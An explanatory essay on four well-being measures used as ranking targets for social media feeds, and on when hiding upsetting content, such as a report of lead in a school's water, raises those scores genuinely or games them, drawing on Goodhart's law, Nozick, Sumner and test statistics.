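# Mood, user surveys and life satisfaction as ranking targets, and which of them rise when unsettling content is hidden

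## Four measures a feed can be ranked by, and what hiding content means

Social media feeds, video sites and search engines hold far more material than anyone could look at, so each uses a ranking system, software that scores the available items for a particular user and puts the highest scores first. Drawing on a workshop of platform staff and academics, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms build that score mainly from predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will click, like, share or keep watching. The quantity a system is built or tuned to raise is its ranking target. The target can also be a measure of how users feel or what they judge good. Four candidates are mood in the moment, surveys after a session, the considered judgement that something was worth the time,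 and satisfaction with life as a whole.

These four measures can rank the same post differently. Suppose a mother opens her feed one evening, and the local newspaper has accurately reported that tests found lead in the drinking water at her son's school. The system can place the report near the top or so far down that she will never reach it. If she sees it and a researcher asks a minute later how she feels, she will say anxious and angry. If she is asked at the end of the session how satisfied she is with the app, her answer could go either way, since the evening was unpleasant but she learned something. If she is asked whether the post was worth her time, she will say it completely was. A survey a month later about her life as a whole will probably get the same answer whether or not she saw the report, unless the lead goes on harming her son for years, and by then nobody will trace her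 answer back to a feed.

### Four questions about a moment, a session, an item and a life

**Experienced affect** is how a person feels at a given moment. Psychologists measure it by experience sampling, in which they prompt people during ordinary life to report what they feel right then. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method in the feed of X, formerly Twitter, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension inserted short surveys among the posts. Some asked how the user felt about the opposing political party. The others measured mood by asking "How much do you feel" about one negative emotion (sad or angry) and one positive emotion (excited or calm). Users rated each emotion on a slider from 0 ("None at all") to 100 ("Extremely"). The researchers hid the number and gave the slider no starting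 position, so that neither would anchor the answer.

Statistical offices have slower ways to measure mood. OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a guide for official surveys, recommends a diary in which people rate each episode of the day from −3 to +3 in answer to "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" In a shorter form, people rate how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness, worry, calm and sadness yesterday, from 0 to 10. The guide restricts this form to surveys of at least 2,000 people because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual.

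A **post-session survey** follows a period of use and covers either users' satisfaction with the session or experiences they recall from it. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms ask at the start of the next session, and they reproduce a YouTube example from 2023: "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" Three of the listed complaints are about too much of something (spoilers, clickbait, celebrities), and only one is about too few videos from new topics or channels. Users can more easily report videos that annoyed them than videos they never knew existed.

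Recalled feelings also belong here. At the end of their experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked participants how often social media had made them feel each of 15 emotions over the previous week, from "never" to "all the time". Anger and sadness appear on this list and on the slider, but the later answer relies on participants' memory of a week and may not equal the sum of what they felt in each moment.

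**Reflective endorsement** is a considered judgement that an item, or a period of use, was worth having. The standard question is "Is this post worth your time?", which Facebook has asked users since 2019 (Gupta, 2021, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*). *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Facebook's parent company Meta, gives the video version as "Was this video worth your time?", with five answers from "Completely" to "Not at all".

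How reflective the survey answers are depends on when the question is asked. Gupta presents the surveys as largely separate from a person's immediate reaction to a post. But the video survey that Bakhshi and colleagues describe appears directly after the video, a moment they chose so that the viewer's emotional response would still be fresh. An answer given right after an upsetting clip may be closer to a mood report than the wording suggests. Participants in the 2024 workshop also complained that five-point questions like these mostly produce fours and fives, and that "worth your time" does little to separate the somewhat worthwhile from the very worthwhile.

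A star rating can reflect satisfaction or endorsement. A viewer might give a video five stars because it was enjoyable or because it was worthwhile, and the stars alone don't show which. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* describes a survey that asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and, if the rating is high or low, to give a reason, such as that the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time".

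**Evaluative life satisfaction** is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. The best-known questionnaire is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The form *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024) includes "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". The other three concern whether the conditions of the respondent's life are excellent, whether they have got the important things so far, and whether they would change almost nothing if they could live it over. The total runs from 5 to 35, with 20 as neutral. Carnegie Mellon University's *Life Satisfaction* notes that the scale has no time frame.

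The Cantril ladder, which Hadley Cantril introduced in 1965, measures life satisfaction by asking respondents to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the "best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst, and to say which step they are on now. Gallup, in *Understanding How Gallup Uses the Cantril Scale*, adds a second question about where they expect to be in five years. The OECD prefers a plainer question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Its notes for interviewers explain that "these days" is meant to draw out a judgement rather than the respondent's current emotional state. They also warn against asking the question straight after others that are likely to stir strong feelings, which suggests that mood can affect the answer.

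Some instruments don't fit neatly into any of the four measures. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 Well-Being Index has five statements about the past two weeks. Four are about feeling cheerful, calm, active and rested, and the fifth is "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me". Respondents say how much of the time each was true, from "at no time" (0) to "all of the time" (5), and the sum is multiplied by 4 to give a score from 0 to 100. The OECD classes the index under mental health rather than experienced affect, even though the statements are mostly about mood, because the two-week window is meant to catch moods that persist. One bad evening out of fourteen may not change any of the five answers, and if it changes one answer by one step, the score moves by 4 points. A rise in the score after a change to a feed is therefore evidence about a run of days, and an unchanged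 score is only weak evidence that nothing happened in any particular hour.

Psychologists distinguished feelings from judgements of life before social media existed. In the 1980s, the psychologist Diener defined subjective well-being as frequent pleasant feelings, infrequent unpleasant ones, and a favourable judgement of one's life, which he treated as a separate component rather than the total of the feelings. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, went further and distinguished well-being as people experience it from well-being as they assess it looking back. Gallup cites a 2009 chapter on income, which both men helped write, for the idea of a continuum from judgements of life to daily feelings, with the ladder near the judgement end. Ladder scores correlate with income across countries, while daily feelings seem to correlate more with time spent in company. OECD's *Measuring subjective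 well-being* (2025) includes both judgements and feelings and adds eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and that what one does has meaning. Its main eudaimonic question is whether the things a person does in life are "worthwhile". Platforms use similar wording when they ask whether something was "worth your time", but they are asking about a single clip.

### How a survey answer becomes a place in the feed

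A platform cannot ask every user about every post, but it can collect a few answers and predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how to do this for Facebook's short videos. The survey question is about interest ("To what extent does this video match your interests?"), but the same steps would work for any question about a single item.

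1. Each day the system picks some viewing sessions at random and shows one question about a video the user has just watched.
2. Analysts weight the answers to correct for who received the survey and who bothered to reply, and reduce the five options to two, roughly yes and no.
3. Engineers train a small model to predict the yes or no. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes about that user and that video.
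4. Since those inputs exist for everyone, the model can estimate an answer for people who have never seen a survey.
5. The estimate enters the formula that orders the videos, next to the predictions of engagement.

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes more than a thousand candidate posts per Facebook user per day. A light model cuts these to about 500. Heavier models then estimate how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it or take other actions, and the system combines these estimates into one score. The company also uses surveys indirectly at this stage, to decide which of those actions are signs of value and so deserve weight.

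Bakhshi and colleagues publish the arithmetic of one such adjustment. Their question is how likely the user is to come back for more posts like this one. Call the predicted chance of a favourable answer p. Then:

- if p is above 0.76, final score = base score + α
- if p is below 0.38, final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p)
- in between, the score stays as it was

Here α and β are positive constants that the engineers tune. Every video above the upper threshold gets the same boost, while the penalty below the lower threshold grows as p falls. A video at 0.37 loses almost nothing, and one at 0.08 loses 0.3β. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of the positive predictions above it would be right, and the lower one so that 60% of the negative predictions below it would be right. So viewers would not have marked down about four in ten of the videos that the system demotes. The system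 demotes videos on weaker evidence than it promotes them, and this difference matters more to the question of hiding content than the exact constants do.

The predictions are generally rough. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check its model against them. Even so, a system of this kind directly raises the predicted answers, and it raises the real ones only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

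A company can also leave a measure out of the formula and use it to choose between two versions of the system. Engineers give version A to one random group of users and version B to another, compare the average answers, and keep the better version. Because "the platform maximises X" can refer to either use, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three kinds of metric: those inside the ranking function, those that decide a launch after a test of a week or two, and those that teams track over 6 to 12 months against a group of users who never received the new features. Piccardi and colleagues used their mood slider only to compare two feeds, not to decide where posts appeared.

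Life satisfaction can guide ranking more or less only through tests that compare versions of the feed. A post can have a predicted chance of being worth someone's time, but it has no ladder score, and a user who moves from step 6 to step 7 over a year has seen many thousands of posts that may or may not have contributed. Session surveys have a milder form of the same problem, since somebody has to decide which posts in the session earned the rating. Mood and endorsement are easy to attach to single posts, so predictions of them can go straight into the ranking formula, where they slightly shift the order of every feed. A launch test affects the feed only when someone acts on the result. But a company that runs hundreds of tests a year and keeps each winner is also tuning its system towards the measure, just more slowly, and this can push school-water stories down the feed without anyone intending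 it.

### What counts as hiding

Hiding content means removing posts, moving them so far down that few people see them, or leaving material out of an answer. With a thousand candidates a day, most posts go unseen under any ranking, so the useful comparison is with the same feed ranked without the measure in question. If the report on the school's water would have been fourth and is now four-hundredth because a model predicted that it would spoil her evening, the system has hidden it.

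Demoting a post can hide it from most users, even though it remains in the feed for anyone who looks. Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile and antidemocratic political posts down the feed, where users could still reach them by scrolling through several further loads of posts. Exposure to the targeted posts fell by 91.2% compared with the control group. Half the participants viewed 94 posts a day or fewer, so they were unlikely to see a post ranked in the hundreds.

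YouTube demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, but leaves them on the site, where people can still find them in other ways. After it began doing this in 2019, people in the US spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube says it doesn't remove these videos because there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation, and people's views of it can differ with their backgrounds.

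A warning label leaves the post in its place. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, compared labels with two ways of hiding posts, downranking and removal. Relative to an engagement-ranked feed, downranking reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of answers between people) and removal reduced it by 0.20. The labels backfired with conservatives. Participants were no less satisfied with the downranked feed, so a satisfaction survey would not have counted against that degree of hiding. An AI assistant that leaves a fact out of its answer goes further than any of these treatments, because the user can't scroll down to find it.

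Unsettling content is content that makes people feel worse when they see it, whether or not it is true, useful or valued later. Much of it is harassment, gore or abuse, which few people would miss. But a good deal of dissent is unsettling too, because people find it unpleasant to hear that their party has lied, their church has covered something up or a war they support is going badly, and the more they care, the more unpleasant it is. A view held by only a tenth of a community is almost bound to be unwelcome to many of the other nine tenths, and any average of the community's reactions will mostly reflect theirs.

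That displeasure can affect how posts are ranked. Meta's public account of Facebook's feed describes more than 100 prediction models, including one for how likely a user is to react with anger, and states that predicted anger reduces a post's distribution. Gupta described plans to look at posts with many angry reactions to work out what people want less of, and to ask users whether they want more or fewer posts on topics such as cooking, sports or politics. None of this singles out dissent, but an angry reaction to a racist joke is the same click as an angry reaction to a well-documented accusation against a popular mayor, so a model that learns from clicks needs other information to tell them apart.

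A personalised model, which predicts each user's reaction separately, will keep showing the accusation to the mayor's opponents, who enjoy it, and withhold it from his supporters. Total views of the post might hardly fall, even though the people it was meant to persuade stop seeing it. The mechanism alone doesn't show how often this happens to dissenting posts in practice, which has to be measured. A rise in the supporters' mood after such posts disappear doesn't show whether they are better off. That takes a separate test for gaming, meaning a rise in the measure without the benefit it is supposed to track.

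## When a higher score is a real benefit and when it is gaming

Suppose a ranking system hides two things from a mother's feed on the same evening: a report of lead in the water at her child's school, and a run of abusive replies from strangers who found her photograph. Both omissions will improve her mood that night. Most people would be grateful that the system hid the abuse and furious that it hid the report, but a mood score can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires a view about what makes a person's life go well for that person.

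### The hedonist case for a calmer feed

Hedonists about well-being hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Jeremy Bentham explained how to measure both in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A pleasure or pain counts for more the more intense, lasting, certain and near it is. To judge an act, Bentham also considers its "fecundity", the chance that the feeling it produces will lead to more of the same kind, and its "purity", the chance that the feeling won't lead to the opposite kind. He subtracts one person's pains from their pleasures, counting both immediate and later ones, and then does the same for everyone else the act affects.

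Hiding the abuse benefits her by this arithmetic. The replies would have hurt her and, unless one was a credible threat, told her nothing useful. Hiding the water report also spares her a bad evening, but that relief is impure in Bentham's sense, because her son goes on drinking the water. A hedonist can therefore object to hiding the report without valuing truth for its own sake. But a survey at ten o'clock can't provide the basis for that objection, because it measures only her immediate feelings.

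Daniel Kahneman turned Bentham's sum into something researchers could measure. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defined a person's happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad each moment in it felt. If u(t) is the feeling at moment t and the period lasts from 0 to T, then

H = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

People's reports of each moment are subjective, and "objective" refers to the fixed rule for combining them. Kahneman and Riis list the assumptions behind the rule in *Living, and thinking about it*. People must be able to tell good moments from bad ones and rank their intensity, and ratings must be comparable between people. Every moment gets equal weight, and the order of the feelings doesn't affect the total.

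One argument for trusting people's ratings of the moment over their later judgements comes from an experiment with cold water. In one trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, participants tended to choose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. People seem to remember an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If memory is that unreliable, a platform has some reason to trust a mood slider over what users say afterwards, and users benefit somewhat from a feed with more pleasant moments.

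Kahneman later gave up part of this position. In 1999 he had treated people's judgements of their lives as flawed indicators of happiness, but with Riis he wrote that these judgements matter in their own right, because people act on them and care about the story of their lives. Among 1,018 working women in Texas, life satisfaction and feelings over one day correlated at 0.38, too weakly for either measure to substitute for the other.

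Even Kahneman and two colleagues, who revived Bentham in a 1997 paper, applied the method only where a "separate value judgement" had already made felt experience the right criterion. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asks what that judgement could be. He proposes that the measure must capture everything the person feels at the time, and that the measured slice of life must have no effect on the rest of it. He could not think of any episode that leaves the rest of a life unchanged, and an evening without the water report certainly affects what comes after it. Researchers could measure for a week or a year, but any window shorter than a lifetime may miss some of the damage.

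### The experience machine

Hedonists can object to hiding a danger because its consequences eventually hurt the user, but they have much less to object to when the consequences never reach him. Suppose the accusation against the popular mayor is true, but the feed never shows it to one of his supporters, who dies still admiring the mayor. The supporter's experiences are at least as pleasant as they would have been if he had seen it. Has he lost anything?

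In *The Experience Machine*, a well-known thought experiment, Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a library, forget that you chose them, and come out briefly to pick the next two years. Nozick thought we would refuse to enter because we want to do things and not only feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

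Nozick's 1989 version includes a case closer to the mayor's supporter. A man takes pride in his art, marriage and children, but his friends snicker at the art, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick argues that few of us would want that life for our own children, because the man's pleasure depends on believing that his art and family are as he wants them to be. The supporter likewise wants an honest mayor, not just the belief that he has one.

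Nozick's conclusion is more moderate than its reputation. He objects to spending a life in the experience machine but allows that its pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". Feelings still count for him, since he remarks in *The examined life* (Nozick, 1989) that we wouldn't plug into an anaesthetising machine either. A quiet evening on a filtered feed looks like a limited dose, but relying on that feed for all one's news about the city for ten years looks like far more than that.

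Experiments reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* have since weakened the argument. In a study by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug in. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard told participants that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, and only 13% chose to. The usual explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to keep things as they are.

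The 13% comes from a version in which the participant's real life was in a prison. When De Brigard left the real life undescribed, or made it that of a rich artist, participants split about evenly. The rich artist version seems to me the better evidence of bias, because leaving offered both comfort and reality and about half still stayed, though some may have been reluctant to abandon the people they knew inside the machine.

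Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, concludes that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to plug into an experience machine. Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half their life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine for that stranger. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds risk aversion as an explanation.

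These results undercut the claim that nearly everyone ranks reality above pleasure. Reality still counted for something, because 45% chose it for the stranger even though it meant less pleasure. When another study made the two lives equally pleasant, more than 90% picked the real one, although they couldn't answer that the two were equally good. The bias itself may be the more useful finding for feeds. If people tend to keep whatever arrangement they are in, leaving a filtered feed on its default setting doesn't show that a user endorses the filtering.

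### Satisfaction that is informed and the user's own

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner agrees with the hedonists that nothing can make a person's life better or worse unless it affects their experience, directly or indirectly. But he denies that well-being consists only of inner states. People who discover that a friendship was fake are hurt and angry, and that reaction makes sense only if they cared whether the friendship was real as well as how it seemed.

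In a 1996 book, Sumner argued that satisfaction with one's life counts as well-being only when it is informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008) sets out and criticises both conditions in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*. The first condition covers only the parts of life that clearly matter to the person, and she meets it when no further information about them would change her assessment.

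Under this condition, a feed can drop gore, insults and most of the day's bad news, since none of it would change how the mother judges her own life. It can't drop the water report. It also can't hide the accusation from a supporter who cares whether his mayor is honest, even though nobody has told him anything false. Petersen also words the condition as a ban on satisfaction that rests on false beliefs. That version could permit a feed that keeps people ignorant without misleading them, so the wording about further information works better for judging omissions.

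In one of Petersen's objections, a man holds a gun to your head, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on a strict reading of Sumner you were not badly off at the time, which is hard to accept. The information condition is more plausible as a limit on which satisfactions count than as a limit on which sufferings count. A false rumour that the school's water is poisoned harms the mother who believes it, so hiding the rumour from her is a real benefit.

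Sumner's autonomy condition deals with a different problem. People may report being satisfied because poverty or domination has lowered the standard by which they judge. His examples, in the spirit of the economist Amartya Sen, are a hopeless beggar, a landless labourer and a dominated housewife. Philosophers call such attitudes adaptive preferences. The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A feed could encourage adaptive preferences by hiding comparisons. A cleaner who never sees what other cleaners earn, or that those in the next city won a raise, may sincerely put herself on step 8 of the ladder.

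Showing her one of the missing posts might not help much, because she would judge it by a standard shaped by years without such posts. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes the theoretical difficulty. Anyone who defines well-being in terms of people's attitudes must separate the flawed attitudes from the sound ones, which is hard to do while still treating each person as the final authority on her own life.

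Life satisfaction surveys do not check either of Sumner's conditions. They record the answer as given, and *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything in them. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) notes that hedonism is built on feelings and desire theories on wants, which leaves room for a life satisfaction theory built on judgements. But the philosopher Daniel Haybron doubts that these judgements track welfare closely. Someone may call a hard life satisfactory out of gratitude, or call a comfortable one unsatisfactory because she won't settle for it, and her answer can change with the perspective she takes. The philosopher Fred Feldman objects that many people have made no judgement of their whole life at a given moment, so a theorist must either leave them out or rely on what they would have said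 if asked.

National surveys give some support to the worry about standards. Kahneman and Riis found that across 18 rich Western countries, average life satisfaction correlated strongly with self-rated health (0.85), but self-rated health did not correlate with life expectancy (−0.03). The French rated themselves much less healthy than Americans did, but lived three years longer. Kahneman and Riis suspect that cultural differences in how people answer surveys affect both ratings. Similarly, if ladder scores rise after a change to a feed, users' lives may have improved, or users may only be comparing their lives with something else.

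### Asking not to see something

A woman who has just had a miscarriage may ask an app to stop showing her photographs of babies. She knows that other people are having them, and she would learn nothing she needs from more photographs. Sumner thinks it "excessively puritanical" to insist that reality always serves us better than an evening of illusion. The woman's request is milder, since it involves no illusion.

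Economists and psychologists study such choices as information avoidance. Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein use the term only when people know the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein argue that people deciding whether to know something weigh whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand the world. The baby photographs are painful for the woman and give her little to act on. The water report is also painful, but the mother can respond by switching her son to bottled water the next day.

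People can reasonably choose to stay ignorant even about important matters. Petersen imagines a businessman whose family and colleagues deceive him, and who would rather not learn anything that might spoil his contentment. Petersen expects more people to accept that this man's life is going well than would if he had no such wish.

Unlike the businessman and the woman, the mother made no choice. If a model detects that her mood falls after local news and shows her less of it without telling her, it is not acting on her request. She isn't avoiding information in Golman and colleagues' sense, because she doesn't know the report exists. Real requests also have limits. A man who mutes local crime because it makes him anxious probably wasn't thinking of news about a burglar on his own street.

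### A disclosure test for gaming

A working test suggested by these arguments is whether users would still endorse the hiding if they learned what the system had hidden. If they would, the higher score reflects a benefit to them; otherwise, the system has gamed the measure. The mother would endorse hiding the abuse but reject hiding the water report. The woman who muted baby photographs would endorse what the app did. The mayor's supporter might or might not endorse the hiding, and under this test his own judgment decides the case.

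To run the test, researchers would draw a random sample of hidden posts, describe them to the users who missed them, and ask whether the system should have hidden them. The descriptions have to be specific, because users will answer differently about "an upsetting local story" than about "tests found lead at your son's school". To check for status quo bias, the researchers should show the same kinds of posts to a comparison group and ask the same question. If the two groups disagree, some of the apparent endorsement is probably just attachment to the existing feed. Audits that ask people which posts they want to see are similar to this design, but they usually don't tell people what a system has withheld.

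The share of hidden posts that users want back does not measure how much of the increase in the score comes from gaming. Even if users agree with nine out of ten omissions, the tenth may account for most of the improvement in mood, because the most important news can also be the most upsetting.

Describing the baby photographs to the grieving woman would cause some of the pain she asked to avoid, so researchers might have to ask her about categories of content instead. Petersen points out that a fully informed person may dismiss a deceived period of her life at one age and value it at another, and Sumner does not settle which judgement should count. Researchers could ask people straight away and again a month later, which would at least show how often their answers change. The cleaner may endorse the hiding that lowered their expectations, and the disclosure test would then miss the harm.

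The disclosure test's largest omission is that it leaves out everyone other than the user. Bentham's sum includes all the people an act affects, while the test is based only on the answer of the person whose feed changed. Suppose 50,000 of the mayor's supporters learn that the system hid a well-documented accusation against him, and they all say they would rather not have seen it. Hiding it passes the test for every one of them. But the woman who made the accusation has lost the audience she most needed to persuade, and the whole city, including the people who voted against him, may get another four years of a corrupt mayor.

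## Why hiding content raises some measures more than others

When a system hides a post, a user's survey answers can change for three reasons: she avoids any distress the post would have caused, she may notice that something is missing and mind, and her life may go better or worse because of what she didn't see. The four measures weight these effects very differently, so a system can raise some of them more easily than others.

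### A model of the change in a score

The model below is this reference's own reasoning and does not come from a published source. For one user and one hidden post,

change in measure = a × D − b × π × V + c × L

- D is the distress she avoids by not seeing the post.
- V is the loss, as she would judge it if she knew what the system had hidden.
- π is the chance that she finds out, so π × V is the loss she notices.
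- L is the effect on how her life is going by the time someone asks. It is negative if the hiding harms her.

The weights a, b and c depend on the question. Those in the table are judgements based on how each question works, and nobody has estimated them together.

| Measure | Distress avoided (a) | Noticed loss (b) | Effect on her life (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood in the moment | Large | Small, a spell of anger if she finds out | Near zero within a session |
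| Post-session survey | Moderate | Moderate, mainly if she came looking for something | Small |
| Reflective endorsement | Small, but larger if the question comes straight after the post | Large | Small |
| Life satisfaction | Tiny | Tiny | The largest of the four, but slow to appear |

Suppose that reading the report of lead in the school's water would lower the mother's mood by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Hiding it raises her mood score by about 20. Suppose also that reflective endorsement gives distress a weight of 0.2 and noticed loss a weight of 1, and that she would put the loss at 60 points if she knew about it. Ignoring L, hiding the report changes her endorsement of the feed by 4 − 60π, where π is the probability that she finds out. If she is certain to find out, as in the disclosure test for gaming, her endorsement score falls by 56. But if fewer than one in fifteen such users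 ever find out, the average endorsement score rises.

Asking users for a considered judgement protects them only if they know enough to judge, and a system that hides posts without telling them keeps π close to zero.

V is about zero for the abusive replies, because she would lose nothing by missing them. Hiding them raises every measure at least a little, as it should.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is popularly restated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, most of which apply to feeds.

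The closest fit is called intermediary intervention, in which someone acts on a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. Suppose the goal is to keep a mother's son safe and the metric is her mood. Normally what she knows connects the two: if the water is bad, she hears about it and worries. A system that controls what she hears breaks that connection, so her good mood is no longer evidence about the water. It also makes the goal harder to reach, because she would have bought bottled water if she had known.

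A cruder variant is metric manipulation, in which someone changes the metric directly and nothing else. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores. A platform could do much the same by asking its mood question right after a funny clip.

Extremal Goodhart effects appear when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where anyone checked that the metric tracks the goal. In an ordinary feed, the posts that upset people most may be largely abuse and gore, so removing the most upsetting 2% improves mood and helps users. Once those are gone, the most upsetting posts left are more likely to be accurate bad news. A team that tested only the first 2% would have no evidence that removing the next 10% also helps users.

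Regressional effects come from noise. Selecting the posts with the highest scores also selects posts whose scores are too high by luck. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. At that correlation, a post predicted to be 2 standard deviations better than average will, on average, turn out only 0.4 standard deviations better. The same shrinkage applies at the bottom of the ranking, so many posts that the system hides as unwelcome would have been only slightly unwelcome.

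Other people can also exploit a metric once they know about it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. If predicted anger pushes posts down, the mayor's supporters can bury an accusation against him by clicking the angry face on it, even if they aren't angry. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 of the 100 users surveyed had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

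### Measures that barely move and measures that fall

Hiding content can fail to raise a measure for two different reasons. The measure may hardly move whether the hiding helps or harms, or it may fall when the system hides something the person would value. Life satisfaction is mostly insensitive to any single change in a feed. Reflective endorsement can fall when the system hides something people would value, provided they know what they missed. A manager who sees "no significant change" in life satisfaction may take it as a sign that the hiding was harmless, when the measure would probably have shown the same result if it had been harmful.

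Insensitivity is weak protection partly because a large company can measure tiny effects. Suppose engineers give two versions of a feed to two groups of n people each. The difference between the group averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/n) when measured in SDs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times that error. Solving for n gives roughly

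n = 16 / d²

where d is the effect in SDs. An effect of 0.2 SD needs 400 people per group, one of 0.05 SD needs 6,400, and one of 0.01 SD needs 160,000. A university team would struggle to recruit 160,000 people. A platform with a billion users could do it with 0.016% of them in each group, although if only one person in fifty answers surveys, it would have to invite 16 million people to fill both groups.

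A company can also select for an effect when its tests are too small to detect it reliably. Suppose hiding some category of bad news raises life satisfaction by 0.01 SD, and a team tests this on 6,400 people per group. The test will show a significant gain about 8% of the time and a significant loss less than 1% of the time. If the company runs a hundred tests like this and launches the changes that show a significant gain, it will adopt about eight of them, and the feed will gradually hide more bad news. Each adopted change will look at least three times as beneficial as it really is.

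Averages also make a small, widespread relief easier to detect than a rare, serious harm. Suppose hiding local bad news raises everyone's life satisfaction by 0.01 SD, but also lowers it by a full SD for one person in a thousand, because that person needed the news. The harm lowers the average by 0.001 SD. Detecting that drop alone would take 16 million people per group, a hundred times as many as detecting the relief would. Together, the two effects raise the average by 0.009 SD.

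El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the metric and the goal, particularly how often that gap is extremely large. A long-tailed gap makes the strong form more likely. Hiding posts plausibly creates such a gap, since missing one or two of them in her life could harm a user greatly, even though missing most of them would not harm her.

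The length of the test matters too. Users feel relief the same evening, while harm from contaminated water may take years to affect how they view their lives. Life satisfaction depends much more on how life is actually going than on distress, but a two-week test would pick up any small effect of reduced distress and almost none of the effect of the harm. Surveying users again after a year would help, if the company kept a comparison group for that long.

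### Nobody can rate a post they never saw

Reflective endorsement also has missing data, because a platform can ask whether a post was worth someone's time only if that person saw it. The platform has to estimate how people would have rated hidden posts, and it has no ratings to check those estimates against. If a model wrongly predicts that the mayor's supporters won't find the accusation worthwhile, the platform ranks the accusation lower, supporters stop seeing posts like it, and the platform collects no answers that could show the prediction was wrong.

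Mood and life satisfaction do not have missing ratings in this sense, because a researcher can ask anyone how they feel. But people answering those questions don't judge the hidden post either.

The usual remedy is exploration: showing some low-ranked posts at random and asking users about them. Exploration works better for broad categories than for single posts. Suppose the water report is one of a thousand candidates for each of 20,000 users, and the system fills one slot a day in each feed at random. About 20 people will see the report that way. If the platform surveys one viewing in a hundred, it will probably get no answers about the report. It then has to rely on answers about similar posts, but a category such as "local news" also includes road closures and bake sales.

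Even random ratings may fail to reveal what a minority wants. Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender as a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most cells are empty. The system fills them in using a few strong patterns in the ratings it has, and discards weaker patterns as noise. Suppose most users like popular items and a smaller group likes completely different ones. The majority's ratings produce the strongest patterns, so if the system can learn only a limited number, it drops the minority's pattern. It then estimates that users in the smaller group have little interest in the items they like, and recommends popular ones to them.

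The proposed fix is for some members of the majority to deliberately rate a niche item higher than they personally would, which strengthens the minority's pattern until the system detects it. If they overdo it, the system will misclassify them as members of the minority and their own recommendations will get worse.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by simulating such a campaign in data from the book site Goodreads. In the simulation, 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books boosted ten niche books and their authors. Without the campaign, a recommender built on a small language model mostly offered popular books to readers who preferred niche ones. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for those readers and hardly changed overall accuracy. This is encouraging, but the boosters knew which books to boost, and people can't organise a campaign for a report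 they have never heard of.

Showing posts at random can also distress users. It will sometimes show baby photographs to a woman who has just had a miscarriage, or death threats to the person they are aimed at. A platform can exclude some categories in advance, but then it doesn't learn whether it was right to exclude them.

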